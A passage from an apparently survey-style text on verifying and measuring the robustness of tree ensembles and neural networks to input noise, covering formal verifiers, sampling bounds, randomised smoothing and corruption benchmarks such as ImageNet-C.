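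In the three-tree example, VoTE only needs to split at Tree 1, which gives two pieces instead of six. For distances up to 0.58, Tree 2 must output 2, so the total is at least −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. For larger distances, the total is at least 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

For the collision forest of 25 trees with depth 15, this cut the time from 1,637 seconds to 2. It also made it feasible to check some models against noise across whole digit images. A forest of 50 trees with depth 10 was 80.8% robust within the small windows but only 31.4% robust across the whole image. The whole-image check took over two hours, and none of the checks on models with 75 trees of depth 10 finished. Checking time varied greatly between inputs, and in one experiment a single image took 34% of the total.

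Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, developed a similar tool, Silva, and proved its method sound and complete. Silva first examines the boxes that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. For a boosted model of 50 trees with depth 10, it found 94.0% robustness to whole-image noise of one grey level. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had found 16.0% for a model of the same size and almost the same accuracy.

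The difference comes from the models, since VoTE found 92.4% robustness on a model trained with Ranzato and Zanella's settings. The learning rate controls how strongly each new tree corrects earlier errors. Ranzato and Zanella used the default, while the first VoTE study raised it to 0.5. This change may explain the gap, and if so, a single training setting can affect robustness far more than the size of the ensemble.

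Ranzato and Zanella also reported that Silva was faster than VoTE on most models, in one case about 19 times as fast, but they trained separate models for the two tools. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, ran both tools on identical models and found VoTE usually faster. On the slowest forest, VoTE took 7,860 seconds and 68 MB of memory, while Silva took 9,710 seconds and 51,328 MB. VoTE needs little memory because it follows one combination at a time, which also makes it easy to check many inputs in parallel. VoTE finished the same check in 296 seconds on 32 processor cores.

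The 2021 paper also tested requirements other than robustness, using boosted ensembles of 200 trees of depth 10 that imitated the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft. The researchers replaced every training example that violated any of ten required properties, and the resulting models were over 95% accurate. VoTE still found violations in 7 of 175 checks, so removing violations from the training data did not guarantee that the models met the requirements.

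### Solvers and graphs

A different approach is to calculate the smallest disturbance that changes the class, which gives the exact margin at an input. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) does this with mixed-integer programming. The encoding has a yes-or-no variable for each threshold test. Its constraints keep the answers consistent, so a speed below 0.3 must also be below 0.5, and make exactly one leaf per tree active. The solver then searches for the nearest input whose total gives a different class.

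They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, again by reduction from 3-SAT. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and minus the number of clauses if it is false. The sum of the trees' outputs is positive only if every clause is true.

The solver could handle a boosted model of 1,000 trees of depth 4 that distinguishes the digits 2 and 6. Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a hardened model on images in which an attack had changed up to 28 pixels. This model resisted changes to a few pixels much better than the original, but was less robust in the L2 and L∞ norms. It was also much harder to verify, and the solver was still searching after a day.

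Chen and colleagues turn the problem into one about graphs. Each leaf that overlaps the noise box becomes a point, and a line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group shares a common region. (This isn't true of all shapes. The three sides of a triangle meet in pairs but have no common point.) A combination of leaves is therefore possible exactly when its points are all connected to each other, forming a clique.

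With B trees, L leaves per tree and n features, the time for an exact answer grows at most in proportion to the smaller of L^B and (2BL)ⁿ. For 25 trees of depth 10, L^B is about 10⁷⁵. With six features, (2BL)ⁿ is about 10²⁸, which is still huge. With 784 features, (2BL)ⁿ is larger than L^B, so it doesn't lower the bound.

For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues merge the trees into small groups, work out the possible combinations within each group, and add up the worst cases. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, and further merging tightens it. On a boosted model of 300 trees for particle-physics data, their method took 1.3 seconds per input, compared with 68 minutes for mixed-integer programming. The bound averaged 79% of the exact margin.

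They also tested ensembles whose training algorithm had chosen each split to perform well under worst-case noise. For a boosted MNIST model of 200 trees, this raised the average margin from about 3 grey levels to 67 and left the accuracy at 98.0%. Digits may be unusually well suited to this method, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and small changes don't move them across a threshold halfway between. On the particle-physics data, the margin tripled but the accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9%.

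### Rotation combined with lighting

In *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023) used VoTE to check digits that are both rotated and lighter or darker. They rotated each image by up to 10° in tiny steps and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. They then lowered each minimum by two grey levels and raised each maximum by three. These ranges form a box that VoTE can check.

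Half of the training images had been randomly rotated, but the models were still robust on few test images. The most accurate, a boosted model of 20 trees with depth 5, classified 91.6% of the test images correctly but was robust on only 20.2%. A forest of the same size classified 83.2% correctly and was robust on 1.4%.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the models perform "spectacularly poorly" on such images. The box lets each pixel take its value from a different angle, so it contains many images that no rotation can produce, and a counterexample may be one of them. A proof for the box does cover the rotations they tried.

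### Larger ensembles and training for verification

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) avoids the explosion of combinations by introducing "large-spread" ensembles, which are trained so that different trees use well-separated thresholds for the same feature. If these thresholds are more than 2ε apart, L∞ noise can push a feature across the thresholds of only one tree. The same noise can therefore cause every tree's worst case at once, so adding up the worst cases gives the exact answer. These ensembles lost a limited amount of accuracy and were usually more robust than ordinary ones. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to gradient boosting and reports state-of-the-art accuracy.

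Ordinary ensembles remain difficult to verify. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, used mixed-integer programming to verify forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9. Verification time rose steeply with the number and depth of the trees. On the more complex data sets, deeper forests could withstand less noise, but adding trees made little difference once a forest had enough of them. Developers could therefore estimate a suitable margin on a forest with a tenth of the trees, which made the search 10 to over 1,000 times as fast.

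Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, study the harder question of whether changing a few chosen features can greatly change the output anywhere in the domain. Earlier tools looked for a single pair of inputs that showed such a change. The trees' thresholds divide the domain into finitely many regions, and the researchers' tool, XCount, estimates how many of these are affected, with a guaranteed error bound at a stated confidence. They tested it on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. The count weights all regions equally, regardless of their size or whether real inputs fall in them, so it is not a probability of failure.

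## What can sampling show where proof is out of reach?

Verifiers often run out of time on large neural networks and tree ensembles. Sampling only requires running the classifier, so it works for models of any size and design. The simplest test adds random noise to one input many times and counts how often the label changes.

### Counting label changes

Suppose noise flips the label with probability p. The probability of seeing no flips in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

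(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a classifier's label never changes in 10,000 trials with randomly sampled noise, the probability that such noise changes the label is at most about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A single change would raise the bound to 4.7 in 10,000. To show with the same confidence that the probability is at most 1 in 10 million, a developer needs about 30 million trials without a change.

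Higher confidence requires comparatively few extra trials. Going from 95% to 99.999% increases the number of trials from 30 million to 115 million, whereas bounding a flip probability ten times smaller always takes ten times as many. The size of the network affects how long each trial takes but not how many are needed. Anderson and Sojoudi prove a similar result with a general theorem from optimisation. Their formula is more conservative and requires about 27,000 trials for the bound of 3 in 10,000.

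If a test adds random noise to an input 10,000 times and the label never flips, the flip probability is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for the noise distribution in the test. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the input lies 4 standard deviations from a flat decision boundary. Noise then flips the label about 3 times in 100,000, so the test has a 73% chance of finding no flips. If the real sensor's noise has a standard deviation 25% larger, the boundary is only 3.2 standard deviations away and the flip probability is about 7 in 10,000, more than twice the bound.

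The trials must also be independent. A developer who uses each of 100 recordings of sensor noise 100 times has 10,000 noisy inputs but perhaps only 100 independent trials, which give a bound of 3%. The bound also covers only one input, so repeating the test on 3,000 inputs gives 3,000 bounds, and at 95% confidence up to 150 of them could be wrong on average.

### Averaging over a data set

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure the error over a whole data set instead. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs, calculate the model's average error and repeat this many times. Their measure, θ, is the smallest value that the average error stays at or below with 95% probability. For classifiers, the error is a version of the Brier score:

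(1/2n) Σᵢ Σₖ (yᵢₖ − pᵢₖ)²

Here n is the number of inputs, pᵢₖ is the probability the classifier gives class k for input i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The score is 0 for a perfect classifier and 1 for one that is always certain of a wrong class.

A "robustness curve" plots θ divided by the error without noise against the noise level σ. Levene and Harris measure σ in units of each feature's standard deviation. They drew these curves for five small networks, and all of them closely fit the Gompertz function, which is S-shaped. With noise in every numerical feature, the error of an MNIST network doubled at σ = 0.15, while the error of a network that diagnoses heart disease had not quite doubled at σ = 1.

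This comparison favors the heart disease network, whose error without noise was already 0.106, compared with 0.014 for MNIST. The MNIST error could double and still be far lower. Levene and Harris also rank the networks by the shape of their error curves, after rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1. A network that predicts cancer death rates ranks first, although its error doubled at σ = 0.05, a lower noise level than for any other network. This ranking measures how gradually the error approaches its maximum, not how much noise the network can tolerate.

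θ also does not bound the flip probability at any one input. Each misclassified input scores at least ¼, so an average score of 0.027, twice the MNIST baseline, means that the error rate is at most 11%, but the errors could all fall on the same few images.

### Reaching rarer errors

Plain sampling wastes most of its trials on noise that comes nowhere near changing the label. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduce this waste with multilevel splitting, a method that physicists developed for rare events. It tracks the same score gap that verifiers try to bound, and works as follows:

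1. Draw a set of noisy inputs, such as 10,000, and calculate the gap for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among them becomes the new limit.
3. Copy these inputs until there are 10,000 again. Then move each copy in many small random steps that preserve the noise distribution, rejecting any step that takes the gap above the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the inputs have a gap of zero or less, which means that another class has caught up.

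Each round narrows the search to a tenth of the remaining probability. If 10% of the inputs reach a gap of zero after six rounds, the estimated flip probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.1, or 1 in 10 million.

The random steps also require running the network. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per round, this example takes about 60 million runs, which is no better than plain sampling. The method does better at lower probabilities, because each further tenfold drop in probability adds only 10 million runs, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many. Webb and colleagues found that 1,000 inputs and 100 steps gave similar estimates in their main test, which would reduce the 60 million runs to 600,000.

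In that test, a small network predicted from six features whether two cars would collide. An exact verifier had already shown that 172 of 500 properties had counterexamples. Plain sampling with 10 billion trials per property missed 8 of these, while multilevel splitting found counterexamples for all 172. Multilevel splitting typically took about 3 seconds per run, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. It also worked on an image network with about 2 million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

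Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its resistance to random changes of up to 0.2 improved, but its resistance to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. A yes-or-no proof at 0.1 could not have revealed either trend.

An estimate of zero is much weaker evidence than a counterexample. The method stops when its running estimate falls below a chosen threshold, because otherwise it would run forever on a network with no errors. It can also miss an isolated region of errors if the smallest gaps in the early rounds lie elsewhere. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter chose not to use the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

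Tree ensembles pose a further difficulty because their scores change in jumps, while the theory behind the method assumes that the gap varies continuously. Many noisy inputs can therefore have exactly the same gap, in which case the gap does not show which of them are closer to an error.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues use random noise to build a new classifier with a worst-case guarantee. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each with the original classifier f, and reports the most common class. Others had proposed the idea earlier, but with weaker guarantees.

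Suppose the classifier f puts a noisy copy of x in class A with probability p > ½. An attacker then shifts x by a vector v, so the noisy copies are centred on x + v. How far can the probability of class A fall?

The worst case is a classifier whose errors lie where the shift increases the probability of noisy copies the most. For Gaussian noise, this increase depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of v. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to v, with all its errors on the far side. Before the shift, the errors have a total probability of 1 − p, so the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shift brings the centre closer to the boundary by its own length, ‖v‖, and the share of class A falls to:

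Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ)

Class A keeps its majority if this share is above ½, which is true whenever:

‖v‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

This is the certified radius in the L2 norm. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, it is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. A shift of 0.3 leaves class A with at least 87% of the copies, and a shift of 0.58 could reduce its share to 50%. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Their estimate relied on the boundary being nearly flat, but the certified radius holds for any boundary because a flat one is the worst case for the vote.

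The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f. When p is 0.99, f gives another label to 1% of the noisy copies, and those errors can occur anywhere, even at x itself. The smoothed classifier still returns the majority label. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys f therefore has no guarantee.

An advantage of the method is that it doesn't require knowing how f works. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that it applies to any classifier, including tree ensembles, without modification.

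As in the earlier example of a flat boundary, the certified radius is small compared with the noise. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.58 covers a change of only 0.4 grey levels to every value of a 224 × 224 colour image. Covering every possible change of one grey level takes a radius of 1.52. A developer concerned only with random noise may therefore learn more from p, which measures how often f keeps its label under strong noise, than from the radius.

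### What smoothing costs

Nobody can calculate the exact probability p of the most common class under noise for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If 99% of the new copies are assigned that class, the bound is about 98.9% and the certified radius is 0.57, compared with 0.58 if p were known to be 99%.

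The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and 5σ takes 24 million. A larger σ increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognise, so accuracy falls.

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card. Predicting its class without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, using 100 noisy copies of the image. The smoothed classifier abstains if the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also make it abstain by pushing an input towards a tie, even within the certified radius.

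*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a rival method without sampling, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing this chance would take many more copies. But the same 100,000 copies can reduce it to one in a billion if the developer accepts a maximum radius of 3.5σ instead of 3.8σ. The time needed for each input is the more serious objection.

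*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making certification almost ten times as fast by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network near the input. The certificate is only as reliable as this approximation unless the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

### Results on ImageNet

Ordinary classifiers perform poorly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) avoids this training by first removing the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually cleaning up noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. For ImageNet, the diffusion model has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million, far more than exact verifiers can usually handle.

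The noise removal is imperfect and can leave misleading details in the image. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore search for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the best ImageNet results among these methods:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
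|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Removing noise, ordinary classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Removing noise, classifier trained on cleaned images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Each percentage is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at the given radius. The last three rows come from only 100 test images, so the 74% figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Hedayatnia and colleagues also certified 56% of the images at a radius of 1.5, roughly enough to cover any change of one grey level.

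Each column can use a different σ, so a single classifier may not achieve every result in a row. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses this by choosing σ separately for each input. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ, and its own certificate ensures that small disturbances do not change the choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On CIFAR-10, this took 23 seconds per image instead of 14.

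On ImageNet, choosing σ for each image was a compromise between a small fixed σ and a large one. With σ fixed at 0.5, an ordinary classifier with noise removal certified 64.4% of the images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 2.0, because 10,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ, or 1.6. With σ fixed at 1.0, it certified 47.8% at radius 0.5 and 24.0% at radius 2.0. Choosing σ for each image certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0.

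### Bounding the flip probability without sampling error

Other methods calculate the flip probability exactly, or give a range that is certain to contain it. An exact calculation is possible for tree ensembles because they divide the input space into boxes and give every input in a box the same label. The flip probability is then the total probability that noise moves the input into a box with a different label.

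In the three-tree example from the previous section, the input has a distance of 0.60 and a speed of 0.48. In the version where Tree 3 outputs −1.5 at speeds above 0.50, the label changes only if the speed exceeds 0.50 and the distance leaves the range from 0.58 to 0.62. If both features have independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02, each threshold is 1σ away, so the flip probability is Φ(−1) × 2Φ(−1) = 0.159 × 0.317, or 5.0%.

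*Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (Schweimer and Scher, 2022) automates this calculation. The method is practical only for small ensembles, because each feature multiplies the number of boxes by one more than its number of thresholds. For five trees of depth 3 on digits reduced to 25 pixels, each input took between 153 and 927 seconds. Ignoring boxes outside a region that contains at least 99% of the noise cut this to between 1 and 99 seconds, with an error of at most one percentage point. In separate tests on single trees, a million random samples gave almost the same answers as the calculation.

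Neural networks do not divide the input domain into boxes, so a verifier has to look for boxes in which the label never changes or always changes. The total probability of the boxes where it never changes is a lower bound on the probability that the label stays the same. Subtracting the total probability of the boxes where it always changes from 1 gives an upper bound. Any box that crosses the decision boundary remains undecided, and splitting it narrows the gap between the bounds.

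For example, suppose the classifier's threshold is 0.5, the input is 0.45 and the noise is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Cutting the range of noisy inputs into three equal pieces leaves only the top piece undecided, so the flip probability is between 0 and 33%. Halving that piece narrows the bounds to 17% and 33%, and the true value is 25%.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter proposed a branch-and-bound method of this kind in 2024. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the cuts more carefully. Their program takes the most probable undecided box, runs the network on random points inside it, and uses a regression tree to separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. CROWN then checks each new box, or "probabilistic hull". The random points only determine where to cut, so a poor choice of points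 can widen the final range but cannot make it wrong.

Li and colleagues bounded the probability that each of nine ACAS Xu networks gives acceptable advice when its inputs are Gaussian. Each network has 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 neurons. Their program took between 47 and 386 seconds per network, and the resulting probability ranges were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide. A basic branch-and-bound method, which always halves the longest side of a box, did not finish within two hours on any of the nine.

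These ranges are still far too wide to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10 million. For the easiest network, the probability of unacceptable advice was between 0 and 1.5%. If 30,000 trials produced no failures, plain sampling could show that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, but only with 95% confidence.

More inputs make the problem harder. Li and colleagues also tested controllers for landing a rocket, which have 9 inputs and 5 hidden layers of 20 neurons. The program finished in 13 to 34 seconds, but its ranges were between 8 and 65 percentage points wide. Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so sampling remains the practical way to estimate their flip probability.

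## How well do classifiers withstand noise in practice?

Researchers can use sampling to estimate how often noise flips the label of a single input. To compare classifiers, they usually corrupt a standard set of test images and count the errors.

### How ImageNet-C measures robustness

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity. Three of the types are noise:

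- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each value, as a camera does in low light.
- Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light.
- Impulse noise pushes scattered values to extremes, as bit errors can.

The other 12 types are blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital changes (such as lower contrast and JPEG compression). The rules discourage training on any of these, because the test should show how a network handles corruption it was not trained on.

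For each type of corruption, the score is:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here Eₛ is the network's error rate at severity s, and Aₛ is the error rate of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The overall score is the average over the 15 types, multiplied by 100. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. If a network mislabels 40% of the images of each type and AlexNet mislabels 80%, the network scores 50.

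Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. ResNet-50, a standard image network, had a score of 76.7 but a relative score of 105. It made fewer errors than AlexNet overall, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Most of the apparent gain in robustness therefore came from better accuracy on all images.

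A companion test, ImageNet-P, uses sequences of slightly altered images to count label changes instead of errors. As an image's scale gradually changed, a smaller network, ResNet-18, switched labels between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

| Network | Year of test | Error on clean images | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2019 | 43.5% | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 2019 | 23.9% | 76.7 |
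| ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 21.0% | 62.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 2025 | 12.1% | 33.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 10.9% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2025 | 12.7% | 24.1 |
| PEcore | 2025 | 10.7% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | 11.6% | 19.6 |

The newer results come from *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a vision model with 7 billion parameters. Each of the five models in this comparison turns an image into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures then picks the class. DINOv3's score is 74% lower than ResNet-50's, and its error on clean images is 51% lower. The comparison is approximate because the 2025 tests used larger images.

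Accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of robustness among the recent models. EVA-CLIP and DINOv3 differ in accuracy by only half a percentage point on clean images, but EVA-CLIP's corruption score is 68% higher.

Training data probably explains part of the progress. *DINOv2* (2023) reports ImageNet-C scores, where lower is better, of 61.4 for a model trained only on ImageNet and 45.3 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images from the web. *LAION-C* (2025) found that such web collections contain noisy, blurred and compressed pictures. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore no longer evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar corruption, although it still measures how well the model handles the benchmark's 15 corruption types.

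Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 models and 19 people on a task with 16 classes. The best model performed about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and far better on the other three. Recent models can therefore handle some kinds of corruption that were probably missing from their training data.

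However, training on web images does not guarantee robustness. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for a version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. This version correctly labelled 13.0% of images with Gaussian noise and averaged 25.7% accuracy across the 15 corruptions.

### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. On multiple-choice questions, they act as classifiers whose classes are the possible answers. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models under 133 kinds and strengths of corruption. On MMBench, a set of questions about everyday images, the nine models in the main comparison answered 85% to 91% correctly when the images were clean.

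Strong noise often did little damage. Slight glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Enlarging and warping the image did the most damage, lowering accuracy by up to 34 points. This loss is larger than it appears, because the models could answer about 40% of the questions without the image. For the worst-affected model, the corruption removed 70% of the accuracy gained from seeing the image.

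*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) found that noise had a larger effect. At one fairly high severity, noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for six proprietary models and 11.3 points for eight open ones. One open model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, lost only 3.3 points. The two benchmarks use different questions and severity scales, which may explain why their results differ.

### Noise in text and sound

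*Modality Fault Lines* also corrupted text by deleting words or shuffling their order. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest proprietary model in the test, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the smallest open one, both lost between 8 and 14 points, so size evidently gave little protection. Some of these losses may not be failures of robustness, though, because deleting a word such as "not" can change the right answer.

Engineers can often reduce the noise in audio before it reaches the classifier. DCASE, a research community for sound recognition, runs a challenge in which teams detect abnormal sounds from machines such as sewing machines and toy drones. The teams receive simultaneous recordings from several microphones at different distances from the machine.

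A microphone far from the machine picks up less of its sound and can serve as a reference for the background noise. Suppose it records only background noise that has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise at the near microphone. Subtracting the best linear prediction of the near microphone's noise from its signal leaves 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the noise variance. This reduces the standard deviation of the noise by 56% without any change to the classifier.

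### Does robustness to one noise carry over to another?

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks similar to ResNet-50 to sort images into 16 classes. Each network learned from images with a single type of distortion and outperformed people on that type. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, look much alike to a person. However, a network trained on either one was close to chance on the other.

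Training on more varied images did not solve the problem. Two further networks each learned from eight kinds of images, with one of the two noises left out. They correctly labelled only 11% to 14% of images with the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise and 6.25% for guessing.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found much better transfer between types of noise. On CIFAR-10, training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under shot noise from 67.7% to 92.3% and under impulse noise from 54.3% to 83.1%. Training on every available corruption except impulse noise gave 90.2% accuracy under impulse noise.

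The difference may come from how closely the training noise resembled the test noise. In the last of these experiments, the training images still included two other kinds of noise, whereas Geirhos and colleagues included at most one. They also made the task harder by converting images to greyscale and reducing their contrast before adding uniform noise. Robustness to one kind of noise can carry over to another, but a developer cannot assume that it will.

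### Why training on noise helps

A linear model shows the basic mechanism. Suppose it predicts a number y from an input x as w·x, and training minimises the squared error. If each feature receives independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average error on one example is:

E[(y − w·(x + δ))²] = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖₂²

The first term is the error without noise. The second is a penalty on large weights, so training on noisy data favours small ones.

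Suppose 100 pixels all carry the same useful signal. If a model reads the signal from one pixel with a weight of 1, the penalty is σ². If it gives each of the 100 pixels a weight of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.01σ², because averaging cancels much of the noise. Training with noise therefore favours patterns that extend over many pixels. Faint details need large weights, which amplify the noise. The equation is not exact for deep networks, but noise discourages them from relying on faint details in much the same way.

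Yin and colleagues describe these patterns in terms of frequency. Broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness are low-frequency patterns, while fine textures are high-frequency ones. Natural images contain mostly low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first. That detail can help ordinary networks classify images. When the researchers kept only high frequencies that people can barely see, a network could still learn to label over 50% of ImageNet images correctly.

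Noise training makes a network rely more on low frequencies, which helps against noise but hurts when the corruption itself is mostly low-frequency, as with fog or reduced contrast. The ImageNet results for ResNet-50 show both effects:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
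| Impulse noise | 42.1% | 67.9% | 58.3% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

AutoAugment trains classifiers on images altered by a varied mixture of transformations, which its designers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because the test includes them. The remaining transformations still improved accuracy under fog and reduced contrast.

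Frequency is only part of the explanation. On CIFAR-10, training on random noise with the same frequencies as fog lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3% instead of raising it. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry too much of the image. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that this random noise destroys the normal statistics of natural images.

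### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 points on ImageNet and 2.6 points on CIFAR-10. The tree ensembles in the collision study lost up to 1.2 points, and certified training usually reduces the accuracy of neural networks by much more.

A linear model cannot easily avoid this cost, because it applies the same weights to every image. A deep network could in principle recognise that an image is noisy and rely on fine detail only when the image is clean. Several results suggest that the cost depends on the training method:

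- AutoAugment raised accuracy on clean images by 1 point, but its gain under Gaussian noise was only about half as large as that from noise training.
- *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trains a vision-language model to remove noise from its internal representation of an image. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5% on clean images and from 57.4% to 60.4% under the strongest noise.
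- Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of everyday image edits and found them generally not robust. Further training made them more robust without making them less useful for other tasks.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter when errors are rare. When Li and colleagues trained a large vision model on their six LAION-C distortions, its accuracy on one of them rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. But its accuracy on clean images fell from 99.8% to 99.2%, so it made four times as many errors on them.

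### From artificial noise to natural changes

In practice, images also vary in ways that no noise formula describes, such as new backgrounds, viewpoints and kinds of objects. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to artificial corruption helps with these changes. One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected for an earlier study by repeating the procedure behind the original test set.

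More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so Taori and colleagues corrected for this. They fitted a curve β to 78 models with ordinary training, which predicts a model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the original ones. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ = (accuracy on new images) − β(accuracy on original images)

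For example, if ordinary models with 90% accuracy on the original images typically reach 80% on the new ones, a model that falls from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points.

Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to worst-case attacks. Training on more varied data helped most, but the gains were small and inconsistent. The best of these models exceeded its predicted accuracy by 2.1 points, while another, trained on 300 million images, fell 0.2 points short.

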